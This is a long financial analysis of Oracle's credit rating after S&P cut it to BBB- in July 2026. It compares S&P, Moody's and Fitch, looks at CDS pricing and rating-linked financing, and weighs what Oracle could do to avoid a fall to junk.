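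Dubitsky is right that S&P gives Oracle credit for things it hasn't done yet. The share sales make Oracle's promise more credible, but they only show that it is willing to sell shares while investors want them. S&P is also relying on Oracle being able to sell shares when demand is weak.

### Do S&P's forecasts contradict each other?

Koharki's most specific objection is to S&P's forecasts for 2022 to 2028, in which interest rises 271% and debt rises 412%. Oracle would pay about 28% less interest per dollar of debt in 2028 than in 2022. S&P subtracts cash from debt, which could explain part of the gap, but the leases probably explain more of it.

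Oracle had about $76 billion of borrowings in May 2022, and a 412% rise would bring them to $389 billion. S&P's forecasts of Oracle's cash deficits imply that it will owe only about $190 billion by May 2028, if its dividend and cash balance stay the same. S&P's debt figure must therefore include a lot besides bonds and loans, almost certainly the data-centre leases. American accounting rules treat the rent on most such leases as a running cost, so these leases add to S&P's measure of debt but not to the interest in Oracle's accounts.

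To check this, the table below compares the interest forecast with Oracle's borrowings alone. It has two versions because Koharki may label fiscal years one year earlier than Oracle does, as he does in his date for positive cash flow. Some financial databases label a fiscal year ending in May by the calendar year in which it began.

| $ billion | If "2022" means fiscal 2022 | If "2022" means fiscal 2023 |
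|---|---|---|
| Borrowings at the start | 76 | 90 |
| Interest at the start | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Average interest rate | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Borrowings six years later (estimated) | about 190 | about 190 |
| Interest six years later, after a 271% rise | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Average interest rate | 5.4% | 6.8% |

In both versions, the average rate on Oracle's borrowings rises by roughly half or more, which is the opposite of what Koharki inferred.

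Capitalised interest is one of two weaker explanations for Koharki's gap. When a company borrows to build something, it can add the interest to the asset's cost until the asset is ready, instead of reporting it as an expense. To close the gap this way, Oracle would have to capitalise $4 billion to $5 billion of interest a year. At a 7% interest rate, that would require $56 billion to $70 billion of equipment waiting to enter service throughout the year, which is most of Oracle's planned capital expenditure for fiscal 2027.

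Timing could also make the rate look too low, because interest builds up throughout the year while S&P measures debt on the last day. If adjusted debt rises from $204 billion to $285 billion during fiscal 2028, as estimated earlier, the year's average is 14% below the final figure. That would explain at most about half the gap.

Koharki's worry makes more sense if it includes rent. Once every site is open, Oracle will owe about $15 billion a year on the new leases, more than the interest S&P forecasts in either version. Lenders who look only at interest will miss more than half of Oracle's combined interest and rent.

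The dating also affects S&P's revenue forecast. If Koharki's years run one behind, S&P expects about $169 billion in fiscal 2029, instead of $144 billion in fiscal 2028. The fiscal 2029 forecast is more plausible because it is close to what Oracle would earn if revenue grew at a constant rate from its guidance of $90 billion for fiscal 2027 to its target of $225 billion for fiscal 2030. But that rate gives only about $122 billion for fiscal 2028, so Oracle would have less revenue to support its debt that year.

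### Can the outlook be stable if S&P can't see past 2027?

On the July call, S&P described Oracle as a "show me" story with "limited visibility and lots of question marks". Koharki takes this to mean S&P has little confidence in its forecasts after 2027, and asks how Oracle can then deserve an investment-grade rating.

The lowest investment-grade rating is reasonable for a company that has plenty of cash now but an unclear future. The stable outlook is harder to defend because it runs to about the middle of 2028, and for roughly the second half of that period S&P is relying on forecasts it says it has little confidence in.

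The margin for error is also very small, because S&P forecasts that leverage will peak at 4.4x, only 0.1x below its limit. Based on the earlier estimate of $46.6 billion of EBITDA in fiscal 2027, less than $5 billion of extra debt would bring Oracle to that limit. By comparison, S&P's first forecast of Oracle's capital expenditure for fiscal 2026 was wrong by almost $29 billion.

S&P can defend the stable outlook on the grounds that a brief overshoot wouldn't be enough for a cut, and Oracle could correct a small one by selling $5 billion of shares, a fairly small sale for it. The outlook therefore depends heavily on the promise that Dubitsky objects to. Without that promise, a negative outlook would have fit S&P's doubts better.

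### Why do Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle higher?

In late July, Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, warned that a second agency might cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating by the end of the year. On 2 November, Moody's and Fitch kept their ratings one notch above S&P's, as Oracle prepared to sell more shares and bonds.

| | S&P | Moody's | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term rating | BBB- | Baa2 (equivalent to BBB) | BBB |
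| Outlook | Stable | Negative | Stable |
| Short-term rating | A-3 | P-2 | F2 |
| Latest decision | Cut on 9 July | Affirmed on 2 November | Affirmed on 2 November |

Moody's and S&P's views of Oracle differ less than their ratings do. Moody's changed its outlook from stable to negative in July 2025, expecting high debt and increasingly negative cash flow, according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). At the time, it thought the AI business could bring "dramatic growth and solid profitability". By February 2026, it was telling investors that no other company building AI infrastructure had entered this phase with leverage as high or cash flow as negative as Oracle's.

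Eastmoney reported that Moody's kept its outlook on Oracle negative in November for three reasons: the enormous cost of the buildout, uncertainty about how Oracle will finance it, and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. S&P has already cut its rating over the same concerns, while Moody's is warning that it might. If Moody's cuts by one notch, the two agencies' ratings will match.

Moody's put Oracle's free cash flow at minus $35 billion for the year to August 2026. Oracle's own figures come to about minus $29 billion. The two are probably consistent, because Moody's normally also subtracts dividends, which cost Oracle nearly $6 billion a year.

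Fitch is the most optimistic of the three agencies. According to Eastmoney, it expects Oracle's revenue to exceed $180 billion in fiscal 2029 as the backlog turns into sales, and capital expenditure to fall significantly in fiscal 2029 and 2030. Free cash flow would be clearly positive in fiscal 2029. S&P also expects it to turn positive by that year, so the two agencies disagree more about how to rate Oracle until then than about when it will recover.

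Fitch puts more weight on Oracle's ability to pay its bills in the meantime. Oracle had more than $37 billion of cash and securities and was about to raise another $20 billion. Its debts fall due gradually until 2066, with only about $10 billion due in fiscal 2028, which Fitch expects Oracle to refinance. A company with that much cash and so little debt coming due is unlikely to miss a payment soon, which is a good argument against Dubitsky's view that Oracle should be rated close to default.

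The argument that Oracle has all the money it needs is weaker. On S&P's July forecasts, Oracle would burn about another $37 billion in the rest of fiscal 2027 and $25 billion in fiscal 2028, and pay about $10 billion in dividends. That comes to $72 billion, against $57 billion of cash and new funding. Oracle would have to find another $15 billion by May 2028, although it says it is "fully funded".

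Oracle may be able to do so. It says it has also arranged financing from its suppliers, and it expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Fitch accepts that Oracle's cash and new funding should cover its spending in the near term. Moody's noted that Oracle expected its money to last until the business could fund itself in fiscal 2029, but still listed uncertain financing as a reason for its negative outlook.

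Fitch has also underestimated Oracle's spending. In October 2025, it forecast that capital expenditure would peak at less than half of what Oracle now plans for fiscal 2027, a bigger miss than the one S&P admitted to in July. Its forecast that spending will drop in fiscal 2029 depends on Oracle signing fewer new contracts or getting customers to pay for more of the equipment. Oracle has less control over the contracts it has already signed. According to FI Desk, Fitch analyst Rahul Bhojwani wrote in February that these contracts oblige Oracle to provide the computing capacity, so it can't simply stop building when money gets tight.

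## What would a fall to junk change for Oracle?

If S&P cut Oracle's rating by one more notch, to BB+, most of Oracle's existing debt would cost no more, and index funds would not have to sell its bonds. The cut would hurt Oracle mainly by making new borrowing more expensive, and by leading to tougher terms on future data centres and demands for collateral. Some of this harm has already happened, because bond investors charge Oracle about as much as they charge junk-rated companies.

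### What does Oracle's annual report warn about?

In its annual report, Oracle warned that a downgrade could raise the interest on some of its existing debt and on future borrowing. A downgrade could also make short-term funding more expensive or harder to get, worsen the terms of data-centre leases, and force Oracle to post more collateral. Some customers might no longer be allowed to sign contracts with Oracle, which could also hurt its software business if those customers buy databases as well as AI computing.

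A fall to junk would probably have little effect on Oracle's existing debt. Oracle sold $43 billion of bonds in fiscal 2026, and all but $500 million of them pay a fixed rate. A fixed-rate bond normally pays the same interest even if the borrower's rating falls, although some bonds have a clause that raises the rate after a downgrade.

New debt would cost more. On S&P's July forecasts, Oracle still has to find about $15 billion by May 2028, and it has about $10 billion of old debt to refinance in fiscal 2028. If a junk rating added one percentage point to the interest on that $25 billion, Oracle would pay an extra $250 million a year, about 0.5% of its estimated EBITDA for fiscal 2027. Oracle could afford that, but it would be in more trouble if investors refused to lend when it had chips to pay for.

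A downgrade affects short-term funding most quickly. Oracle can issue up to $10 billion of commercial paper, but it had only $1.5 billion outstanding in May 2026, about 1% of its debt. In July, S&P cut the rating on this paper to A-3, which probably made it harder to sell because many buyers want a higher grade. A junk rating could shut Oracle out of the market altogether. Oracle could easily repay the $1.5 billion, but it would lose a quick way to raise several times that amount.

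### Which contracts depend on the rating?

Ranganathan names two financings explicitly linked to Oracle's rating: a $10 billion revolving credit facility and $14 billion of debt for a data-centre campus in Michigan.

With a revolving credit, banks agree to lend up to a limit, and the company borrows and repays when it likes. Oracle signed this one in March 2026 for five years, replacing a $6 billion facility, and had borrowed nothing under it by the end of May. The interest rate depends on Oracle's rating, though Oracle's summary of the agreement doesn't give the rate for each grade. If Oracle borrowed the full $10 billion, each extra half a percentage point would cost it $50 million a year.

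The campus's owners, rather than Oracle, owe the Michigan debt. In April, the data-centre developer Related Digital (2026) announced that it and the investment firm Blackstone had secured financing for the $16 billion campus they are building for Oracle. The notes pay 7.5% and mature in 2045, according to The Star's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026).

Oracle's rent is supposed to repay the notes. An Oracle subsidiary has leased all four buildings and Oracle guarantees the leases, according to KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency that rated the notes BBB in May. The leases give the subsidiary few rights to leave or withhold rent. KBRA expects the campus's income to average 1.14 times the debt payments, so a shortfall of just over 12% would leave too little income to cover them.

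KBRA could lower the rating of the Michigan notes if the credit quality of Oracle, the tenant, gets worse. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that worked on the deal, also says the notes' rating follows the tenant's. But Related Digital describes the debt as fixed-rate, so a cut to Oracle's rating would probably lower the price of the notes, at a loss to the investors who hold them, without raising Oracle's rent.

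Oracle's bigger problem would be financing its next campus. Clifford Chance writes that the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the rent cap a bond's rating, however well the lease is written. If Oracle were rated junk, a developer that relied on its rent would struggle to sell investment-grade bonds. The developer would have to pay more to borrow, and would want more rent from Oracle.

Larch, the invented software company, pays $3 million a year in rent for 15 years, which is enough to repay a $27 million building loan at 7%. If Larch had been rated junk when it signed and the landlord had to borrow at 9%, the rent would have to be about $3.4 million a year. The higher rent would reduce Larch's profit on the five-year AI contract from $15 million to about $13 million.

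The leases Oracle has already signed should protect it from some of this, because their terms are already agreed. But developers typically build with bank loans or private credit, then repay them by selling bonds once the site is running, according to Clifford Chance. Lenders who expect Oracle to be rated junk by then may be reluctant to fund construction.

Even a BBB rating didn't guarantee easy financing. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data centre for OpenAI because of Oracle's spending and debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that Oracle's debt had nothing to do with its decision.

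### Would investors have to sell Oracle's bonds?

Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, or promise to track an index of only those bonds. When a company's rating drops from investment grade to junk, making it a "fallen angel", these funds have to sell its bonds at about the same time. The main buyers are junk-bond funds, which have much less money to invest, so the price can fall further than the extra risk of default justifies.

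Oracle would be an exceptionally large fallen angel. In July it had about $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index, and it has sold more since. The Next Web ranks it as the index's second-largest issuer outside finance, after Amazon, while *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, a Chinese financial news report, ranks it first.

A cut by S&P alone would not remove those bonds from the index. Bloomberg uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, and Moody's and Fitch both rate Oracle one notch higher than S&P does. The table shows what different cuts would do. Ba1 is Moody's equivalent of BB+, the highest junk rating.

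| | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Middle rating | In the index? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | BBB- | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | Yes |
| S&P cuts by one notch | BB+ | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | Yes |
| All three cut by one notch | BB+ | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- | Yes |
| S&P cuts by one, Moody's by two | BB+ | Ba1 | BBB | BB+ | No |

Oracle's bonds would leave the index only if two agencies rated them junk, which would take at least three notches of cuts between them.

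This fits the view of Lindsay Tyler, the Morgan Stanley credit analyst. In a note on 9 July, Tyler advised investors to watch Moody's next, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？甲骨文五年期CDS创下历史新高* (财联社, 2026). Tyler wrote that a fall to junk wasn't imminent, especially as Oracle could still sell shares and collect prepayments, but that the later risk depended on whether Oracle could carry out its plans and make money from them. Three weeks later, on a podcast, Tyler again called a fall to junk "a medium-term risk".

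Some funds have stricter rules than the index. A fund that uses the lowest of the three ratings would have to sell after a cut by S&P alone, and other investors might sell early to avoid the rush. Some managers can keep bonds that have been downgraded to junk, at least for a while. So another S&P cut would probably cause some forced selling, but much less than $117 billion.

When investors sell Oracle's old bonds to each other, Oracle loses no cash, but it has to pay more interest the next time it borrows, because nobody will buy a new Oracle bond at 7% if the old ones yield 9%.

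### Why is Oracle fighting over its credit rating in Wisconsin?

Oracle is co-developing a large campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and wants We Energies, the local utility, to supply the electricity. The state's Public Service Commission requires very large customers to pay for the new power plants they need, Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reports. If such a customer became insolvent, We Energies' other customers could have to pay the remaining costs.

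To protect them, the commission set a minimum credit rating for data-centre operators. Any operator rated below it has to post collateral, in cash or through lines of credit, which could cost Oracle $100 million or more a year.

Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service gives the minimum rating as AAA-, which doesn't exist on S&P's scale and may be a misprint for A- or AA-. Oracle would have fallen short of either one at BBB as well as at BBB-. Oracle also sued the commission several weeks before the July cut, so the downgrade can't have caused the problem.

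The downgrade weakened Oracle's argument that the collateral isn't needed to protect other customers. We Energies took Oracle's side, and its lawyers wrote that "tens of billions of dollars in Oracle's value would need to be destroyed" before creditors could lose anything. Oracle's shares then halved between June and early August, cutting its market value by roughly $370 billion, and Oracle kept paying its debts. So the utility was right that shareholders would take very large losses before creditors did.

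But the speed of the fall supports the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group that told the court in July that an investment-grade rating gives little warning of trouble that may get worse quickly. It said customers could be left with billions of dollars of costs if an operator got into difficulty and had not posted collateral. We Energies also has a commercial interest in winning Oracle as a customer.

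In July, the commission refused to reconsider the rule. In a court filing on the day of the downgrade, it accused Oracle of seeking "one-off preferential terms".

Oracle can afford $100 million a year, but the rule would matter more if other states copied it. Michigan's regulator has been more accommodating. In March, it declined to revisit its approval of an electricity agreement with Oracle and OpenAI, although the state's attorney general had criticised the fast-track process. A junk rating would make such approvals harder to defend. It would also make collateral more expensive, because banks charge weaker companies more for lines of credit.

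### How have markets priced the risk?

Oracle's shares rose 2.7% on 9 July, the day of the cut, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). The Next Web reported that they fell nearly 6% on a Thursday, most likely 16 July. By early August they were down to $129.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt shows a similar pattern. A credit default swap (CDS) pays out if a borrower defaults. Its yearly price is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, of the insured debt. At 200 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $200,000 a year.

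| Date in 2026 | Five-year CDS (basis points) | Yield on Oracle's bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 198 | – |
| Mid-July | 198 on 17 July, up to 203 on 20 July | about 6.5% (ten-year bonds) |
| Early August | 215 | 7% to 8% |
| 25 November | 356 | – |
| 4 December | 385 | 8.47% (bonds due in 2031) |

赵 writes that the downgrade directly raised Oracle's financing costs, but prices for Oracle's credit default swaps show little sign of it. On 16 July, a week after the cut, the swaps cost about 188 basis points, less than in March. They reached a record the next day, when Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, made investors worry about competition for companies such as OpenAI.

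Most of the increase came after August, while all three agencies kept their ratings unchanged. The swaps reached 356 basis points in late November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), a Chinese market report. They hit another record on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

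In February, Oracle sold five-year bonds that pay 4.95%. At December's yield of 8.47%, those bonds would be worth about 88 cents on the dollar. If Oracle had to borrow February's $25 billion again at rates 3.5 percentage points higher, it would pay almost $900 million more a year. Its borrowing costs have risen this much while all three agencies still rate it investment grade.

### Why do market prices and ratings differ?

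Ratings cover the risk of default, and agencies try not to change them with every piece of news. Even if Oracle pays everything it owes, bond investors can lose money by selling after a second agency has cut its rating, or after Oracle has issued so many new bonds that prices fall. They want a higher yield to cover those risks as well.

CDS prices can therefore make default look more likely than investors think it is. Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default. On that assumption, a price of 385 basis points implies a 27% chance that Oracle defaults within five years. The same calculation gives 6% for a company at 80 basis points, roughly the price for Oracle's peers in August. Historically, only a few percent of companies rated BBB- have defaulted within five years. Part of the gap is a premium for uncertainty. George Catrambone, head of fixed income at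 the investment manager DWS Americas, told Bloomberg that investors want this premium because they don't know whether AI revenue will justify Oracle's debt.

Some of the demand for this insurance probably has little to do with Oracle's own finances. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so an investor who doubts its future can't easily bet against it and may buy insurance on Oracle's debt instead. 财联社 calls Oracle a barometer of AI risk in the American credit market, and the jump after Kimi K3's release fits that description.

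Even so, the swaps were an earlier warning than S&P's downgrade, reaching a record in March, more than three months before it. High yields can also make a default more likely. For example, Larch's AI contract roughly broke even when Larch borrowed at 7%, but at 8.5% Larch would lose about $4.5 million on it, even if the customer paid in full.

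## What would bring another cut, and what can Oracle do to avoid it?

One more cut would take S&P's rating of Oracle to BB+, which is junk. S&P could make that cut if Oracle's debt stays too high, if its cash flow looks unlikely to turn positive by fiscal 2029, or if S&P loses confidence in AI computing as a business. In July, S&P forecast that Oracle would be very close to S&P's limit for its debt. Oracle has since sold another $10 billion of shares, which probably gives it more room, but it has told investors it won't need to sell more before mid-2030.

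### What are S&P's conditions?

According to PPC Land, S&P could lower the rating again if any one of these applies:

1. S&P expects Oracle to sustain adjusted leverage above 4.5x.
2. S&P comes to believe that Oracle is not on a path to positive free operating cash flow by fiscal 2029.
3. S&P takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry as a whole.

S&P can overlook a short breach because its condition uses the word "sustain". If many data centres opened in April and May 2028, for example, leverage might briefly reach 4.6x, because the ratio would include their leases before most of their income. S&P could leave the rating alone if it expected the ratio to fall once the sites had run for a full year. The condition doesn't set a number of months, so S&P decides whether a breach has lasted too long.

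S&P can also cut the rating before leverage reaches 4.5x, because the condition is based on the leverage it expects. In July, it cut the rating when leverage was 3.6x, below the 4x limit.

Koharki describes a stricter test, in which the rating could come under pressure if Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA rises above its current level. That can't be S&P's condition, because S&P forecasts that the ratio will rise from 3.6x to 4.4x and still gave Oracle a stable outlook. S&P analyst Andrew Chang also gave the 4.5x figure directly to Ranganathan.

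The second condition also depends on what S&P expects. The deficits S&P forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 don't trigger it, but S&P could cut the rating in 2027 if it decided that delays had put the fiscal 2029 target out of reach. The third condition has no numerical threshold, so S&P could cut the rating under it even if Oracle's debt and cash flow were on target.

To get back to BBB, Oracle would have to meet its growth targets, consistently generate positive cash flow, and bring leverage down towards the mid-3x range and keep it there. S&P called this unlikely within two years. On the earlier estimates for fiscal 2028, Oracle would have about $285 billion of adjusted debt and $65 billion of adjusted EBITDA. To reach 3.5x, it would have to raise EBITDA by a quarter or replace about $57 billion of debt with new shares. Even then, its cash flow would be negative that year.

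### How much room does Oracle have?

S&P's forecast peak of 4.4x is 0.1x below the limit. There are two simple ways to close that gap:

- **Lower EBITDA:** 4.4 ÷ 4.5 = 0.978, so EBITDA would have to be 2.2% below forecast.
- **Higher debt:** 4.5 ÷ 4.4 = 1.023, so debt would have to be 2.3% above forecast.

The table puts this into dollars, using the earlier estimate of $46.6 billion of adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2027.

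| | Adjusted debt ($ billion) | Adjusted EBITDA ($ billion) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P's forecast peak | 205.0 | 46.6 | 4.4x |
| EBITDA 2.2% lower | 205.0 | 45.6 | 4.5x |
| Debt 2.3% higher | 209.7 | 46.6 | 4.5x |

A $1 billion shortfall in EBITDA therefore raises leverage as much as almost $5 billion of extra debt would. A shortfall of that size is plausible because the estimate assumes that adjusted EBITDA grows by $11.7 billion in a single year. Oracle would reach the limit if it achieved only 91% of that growth.

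Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, also said that gross margins will decline during fiscal 2027 as Oracle ramps up its data centres, Outlook Business reported. S&P probably allowed for this, because Oracle gave that guidance before the downgrade. But $1 billion is only a little over 1% of Oracle's expected revenue, so a small error in S&P's estimate of the decline could amount to that much.

### What can Oracle do?

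The table shows roughly how much each measure would lower the 4.4x peak, using the same estimates. It also shows how each measure would affect cash flow in fiscal 2029, the year named in S&P's second condition.

| Measure | Effect on leverage | Effect on fiscal 2029 cash flow | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell $10 billion of shares instead of borrowing | −0.2x | Small gain from lower interest | Investors |
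| Collect $10 billion more in prepayments | −0.2x | Loss, if Oracle supplies the service that year | Customers |
| Have customers supply $10 billion of chips | −0.2x | Gain, if Oracle would have bought chips that year | Customers |
| Postpone $10 billion of capital expenditure | −0.2x | Loss, if the spending moves into that year | Customers with signed contracts |
| Cut running costs by $1 billion a year | −0.1x | Gain of up to $1 billion | Nobody |
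| Stop the dividend for a year | −0.1x | Almost none | Nobody |
| Open data centres on time | Varies | Large gain | Developers, utilities and chip makers |

Selling shares is the quickest of these. Here is the calculation for a $10 billion sale:

- **If Oracle borrows the $10 billion:** $205 billion ÷ $46.6 billion = 4.40x
- **If Oracle sells shares instead:** $195 billion ÷ $46.6 billion = 4.18x

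The same sale would help less in fiscal 2028, when it would lower leverage by only 0.15x, because EBITDA should be higher by then.

Oracle can sell shares to correct a small miss, but not a very large one. If OpenAI stopped paying in fiscal 2028 and Oracle lost a third of its EBITDA, Oracle would need to sell about $80 billion of shares to get back to 4.5x, even after the $10 billion it sold in November. That is 22% of Oracle's market value on 2 November, and the shares would be worth much less after such news.

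Prepayments lower leverage just as quickly under S&P's formula, which helps with the first condition. They can hurt with the second, because Oracle then has to supply computing power in later years without collecting new cash for it. Oracle expects customers to repay $20 billion to $25 billion of its fiscal 2027 capital expenditure, but Maxson gave no timeline in June.

Oracle can borrow less if customers bring their own chips, although it then earns less. If the AI start-up had supplied its own $70 million of chips to Larch, the invented software company, it might have paid Larch $10 million a year to house and run them. After annual running costs of $5 million and rent of $3 million, Larch would make $10 million over five years, compared with $15 million before interest on the original contract. But Larch would not have to borrow for the chips, so its leverage would stay at 2.5x instead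 of rising to 3.75x. At a 7% interest rate, the original contract only breaks even, so Larch would be better off with the smaller contract.

Slowing construction saves cash immediately but postpones the income that is supposed to reduce leverage. Oracle can't slow it much without breaking contracts it has already signed. It has more freedom to turn down new contracts. That would help most in fiscal 2029, because the equipment for a contract signed in 2027 might not arrive until then.

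Cutting costs by $1 billion a year would lower Oracle's leverage about as much as selling $4 billion to $5 billion of shares, because S&P measures debt against yearly earnings. Job cuts would take time to help, because S&P doesn't add back restructuring costs, so redundancy payments reduce EBITDA in the year of the cuts. Paying staff less in shares wouldn't help the ratio, because S&P already leaves that cost out when it calculates EBITDA.

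Stopping the dividend is one of the easiest measures Oracle could take. It would annoy shareholders, but Oracle doesn't need anyone's permission to do it. Instead, Oracle declared another quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share in September. That comes to about $6.2 billion a year on the number of shares after the November sale, more than the $4.7 billion of extra debt that would have taken Oracle to S&P's limit. Analysts told Ranganathan that they also expected Oracle to cut back on share buybacks. Buying back shares would make little sense if Oracle is selling new ones to protect its rating.

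Opening data centres on time matters more than any of these, because it brings in the EBITDA and cash that S&P is waiting for. It also depends the most on other companies, since developers have to finish the buildings and their lenders have to keep funding them. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for Oracle's Jupiter data centre in New Mexico recently traded at 90 cents on the dollar. Lenders will probably want better terms for the next site, although the developer doesn't have to pay more on this loan.

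These measures can do little to change S&P's view of the whole AI industry, but Oracle can improve S&P's view of Oracle's strategy by delivering on time and signing profitable contracts with customers other than OpenAI.

### What has Oracle done since July?

Oracle (2026) reported in September that it had finished selling $20 billion of common stock through its at-the-market programme. In July, S&P had been counting on that sale. Oracle also opened 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the quarter to August, compared with a little over 1,200 megawatts in all of fiscal 2026.

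Operating income, excluding items such as share-based pay, grew 31% from a year earlier, while revenue grew 30%. Operating income is calculated after depreciation, which must be growing very quickly after so much spending on chips. EBITDA is calculated before depreciation, so it probably grew faster than revenue, which is encouraging for leverage.

Oracle needs revenue growth of about 35% over the remaining three quarters of fiscal 2027 to reach its guidance of at least $90 billion for the year. It expects growth of 30% to 34% in the quarter to November, so growth will have to speed up in the second half of the year.

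Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts during the August quarter. It said the contracts would not change its plans to raise capital, because of how it had structured them. That probably means customers are paying upfront or supplying the chips, as S&P would want.

At its investor day on 28 October, Oracle forecast $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, when analysts had expected it to still be negative (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow by 2029*). Maxson said Oracle would add seven gigawatts of capacity over the next couple of years, taking its total past 10 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028. If the seven gigawatts are counted from September 2026, Oracle has to open about one gigawatt every quarter, somewhat more than it opened in the August quarter.

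Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through May 2030, half from shares and half from debt. According to EconoTimes, the limit covers money raised in the capital markets and excludes refinancing. Oracle can therefore still borrow from its suppliers without breaking the promise. Dina quotes Oracle as saying it expects supplier financing, along with hardware and prepayments from customers, to reduce the cash it needs upfront. But supplier financing only postpones payment, so it is unlikely to lower leverage as S&P measures it.

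### How did the November sale go?

Oracle used up the whole $20 billion on 2 November, five days after promising to limit its fundraising to that amount. Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, reports that Maxson had called it "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle".

The shares had closed at $144.54 on the day of the promise. They were already falling before Oracle announced the sale, and closed at $119.22 on 2 November. Oracle sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, which increased the number of shares by a little under 3%. At the price of $144.54 five days earlier, it would have needed to sell only 69 million to raise the same amount.

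The bonds were also expensive for Oracle. The table shows each bond's spread, the extra interest investors demand above what the US government pays. The spread is a fairer comparison than the full interest rate because government rates had also changed since February.

| Bond due in | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Spread (basis points) | Spread on closest February bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
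| 2029 | 2.00 | 7.00% | 240 | 95 |
| 2031 | 1.75 | 7.45% | 275 | 115 |
| 2033 | 2.25 | 7.85% | 305 | 130 |
| 2037 | 2.50 | 8.00% | 310 | 145 |
| 2046 | 1.50 | 8.65% | 335 | 170 |

Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on these bonds, roughly $160 million more than it would have at February's spreads. It can afford this, but the spreads nearly doubled on the longest maturity and more than doubled on all the others.

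The bond sale also went against what Oracle had said earlier in the year. In February, Oracle described that month's bond sale as a one-time issue, and Axios reported that the company expected to sell no more bonds in 2026. Oracle had planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year but has raised about $70 billion. It had made no binding promise, and it changed the plan because it had more to build. Even so, investors have good reason to doubt that November's sale will be the last.

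S&P cares more about the mix of debt and equity than about the broken forecast. Half of the $70 billion came from shareholders, as Oracle had said it would. The $10 billion of new shares should lower peak leverage from 4.4x to about 4.2x if S&P's July forecast left them out. It probably did, because S&P credited only the $5 billion of preferred stock and the $20 billion at-the-market sale. But Oracle had already said it planned to raise $40 billion in debt and equity, Outlook Business reported, so S&P may have allowed for some of the November sale.

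S&P's rating was still BBB- with a stable outlook the day after Oracle's November share sale, Ehsan reports. Later that month S&P again pointed to Oracle's commitment to staying investment grade, according to Dubitsky. Fitch said it did not expect Oracle to raise much more capital over the period its rating covers, whereas S&P had expected in July that Oracle would keep raising money for two to three years. Oracle agreed not to sell more shares for 60 days after the November sale, until the start of January 2027, with some exceptions.

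Oracle told investors that the new money and its existing cash would last until the buildout can fund itself in fiscal 2029, Eastmoney reported. Based on S&P's July forecasts, Oracle would be about $15 billion short by May 2028. On 20 November, Oracle said its supplier financing was already in place and any further talks with suppliers were "just additional options". It didn't say how much the suppliers had agreed to lend, so outsiders can't tell whether the financing covers the shortfall.

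### How close is Oracle to each condition now?

With peak leverage of 4.2x, Oracle could now take on almost $15 billion of extra debt, or earn 7% less EBITDA than expected, before reaching the 4.5x leverage limit. In July it had room for less than $5 billion of extra debt.

That is still a small margin, given that S&P's forecast of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure was off by $29 billion. If Oracle keeps spending at the pace of the August quarter, it will exceed its fiscal 2027 guidance by $19 billion to $24 billion, and customers would have to pay for a good part of the excess to keep leverage under the limit. Oracle's results for the quarter to November, which should come out later in December, will show whether spending has slowed.

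The second condition looks safer because Oracle's target for fiscal 2029 is $30 billion above what S&P requires, but reaching that target depends on spending much less on equipment. Fitch expects revenue of more than $180 billion that year. In fiscal 2026, Oracle's operations generated 41 cents of cash per dollar of revenue, excluding prepayments. At that rate, $180 billion of revenue would produce about $73 billion of cash, the most Oracle could spend on equipment and still break even. To reach its own target, it could spend no more than about $43 billion, less than half of what it plans for fiscal 2027.

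If Oracle generates only 31 cents per dollar, as S&P's forecast implies for fiscal 2027, it would have to keep spending below about $56 billion to break even. The rate should improve as more sites fill up, since much of the current cost comes from data centres that have just opened. Oracle could also meet S&P's condition by signing fewer new contracts, but it has kept its target of $225 billion of revenue for fiscal 2030. It can probably meet both S&P's condition and its own revenue target only if existing sites fill up quickly or customers bring many of their own chips.

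Oracle said in November that its Abilene campus, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model, was nearly complete. It also said that Shackelford, its next very large campus, had all its permits and was due to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips within weeks. But a site with permits and some chips can still open late.

The third condition is the hardest to judge. In August, S&P Global Ratings projected that capital expenditure by the largest AI infrastructure companies would exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027, and said the companies were funding more of it with debt, leases and guarantees. S&P was concerned about this funding but had not turned against the industry. Since then, Anthropic's stock market debut has shown that investors will still put enormous sums into AI, but OpenAI has struggled to raise money and is reportedly behind on its fourth-quarter revenue goal.

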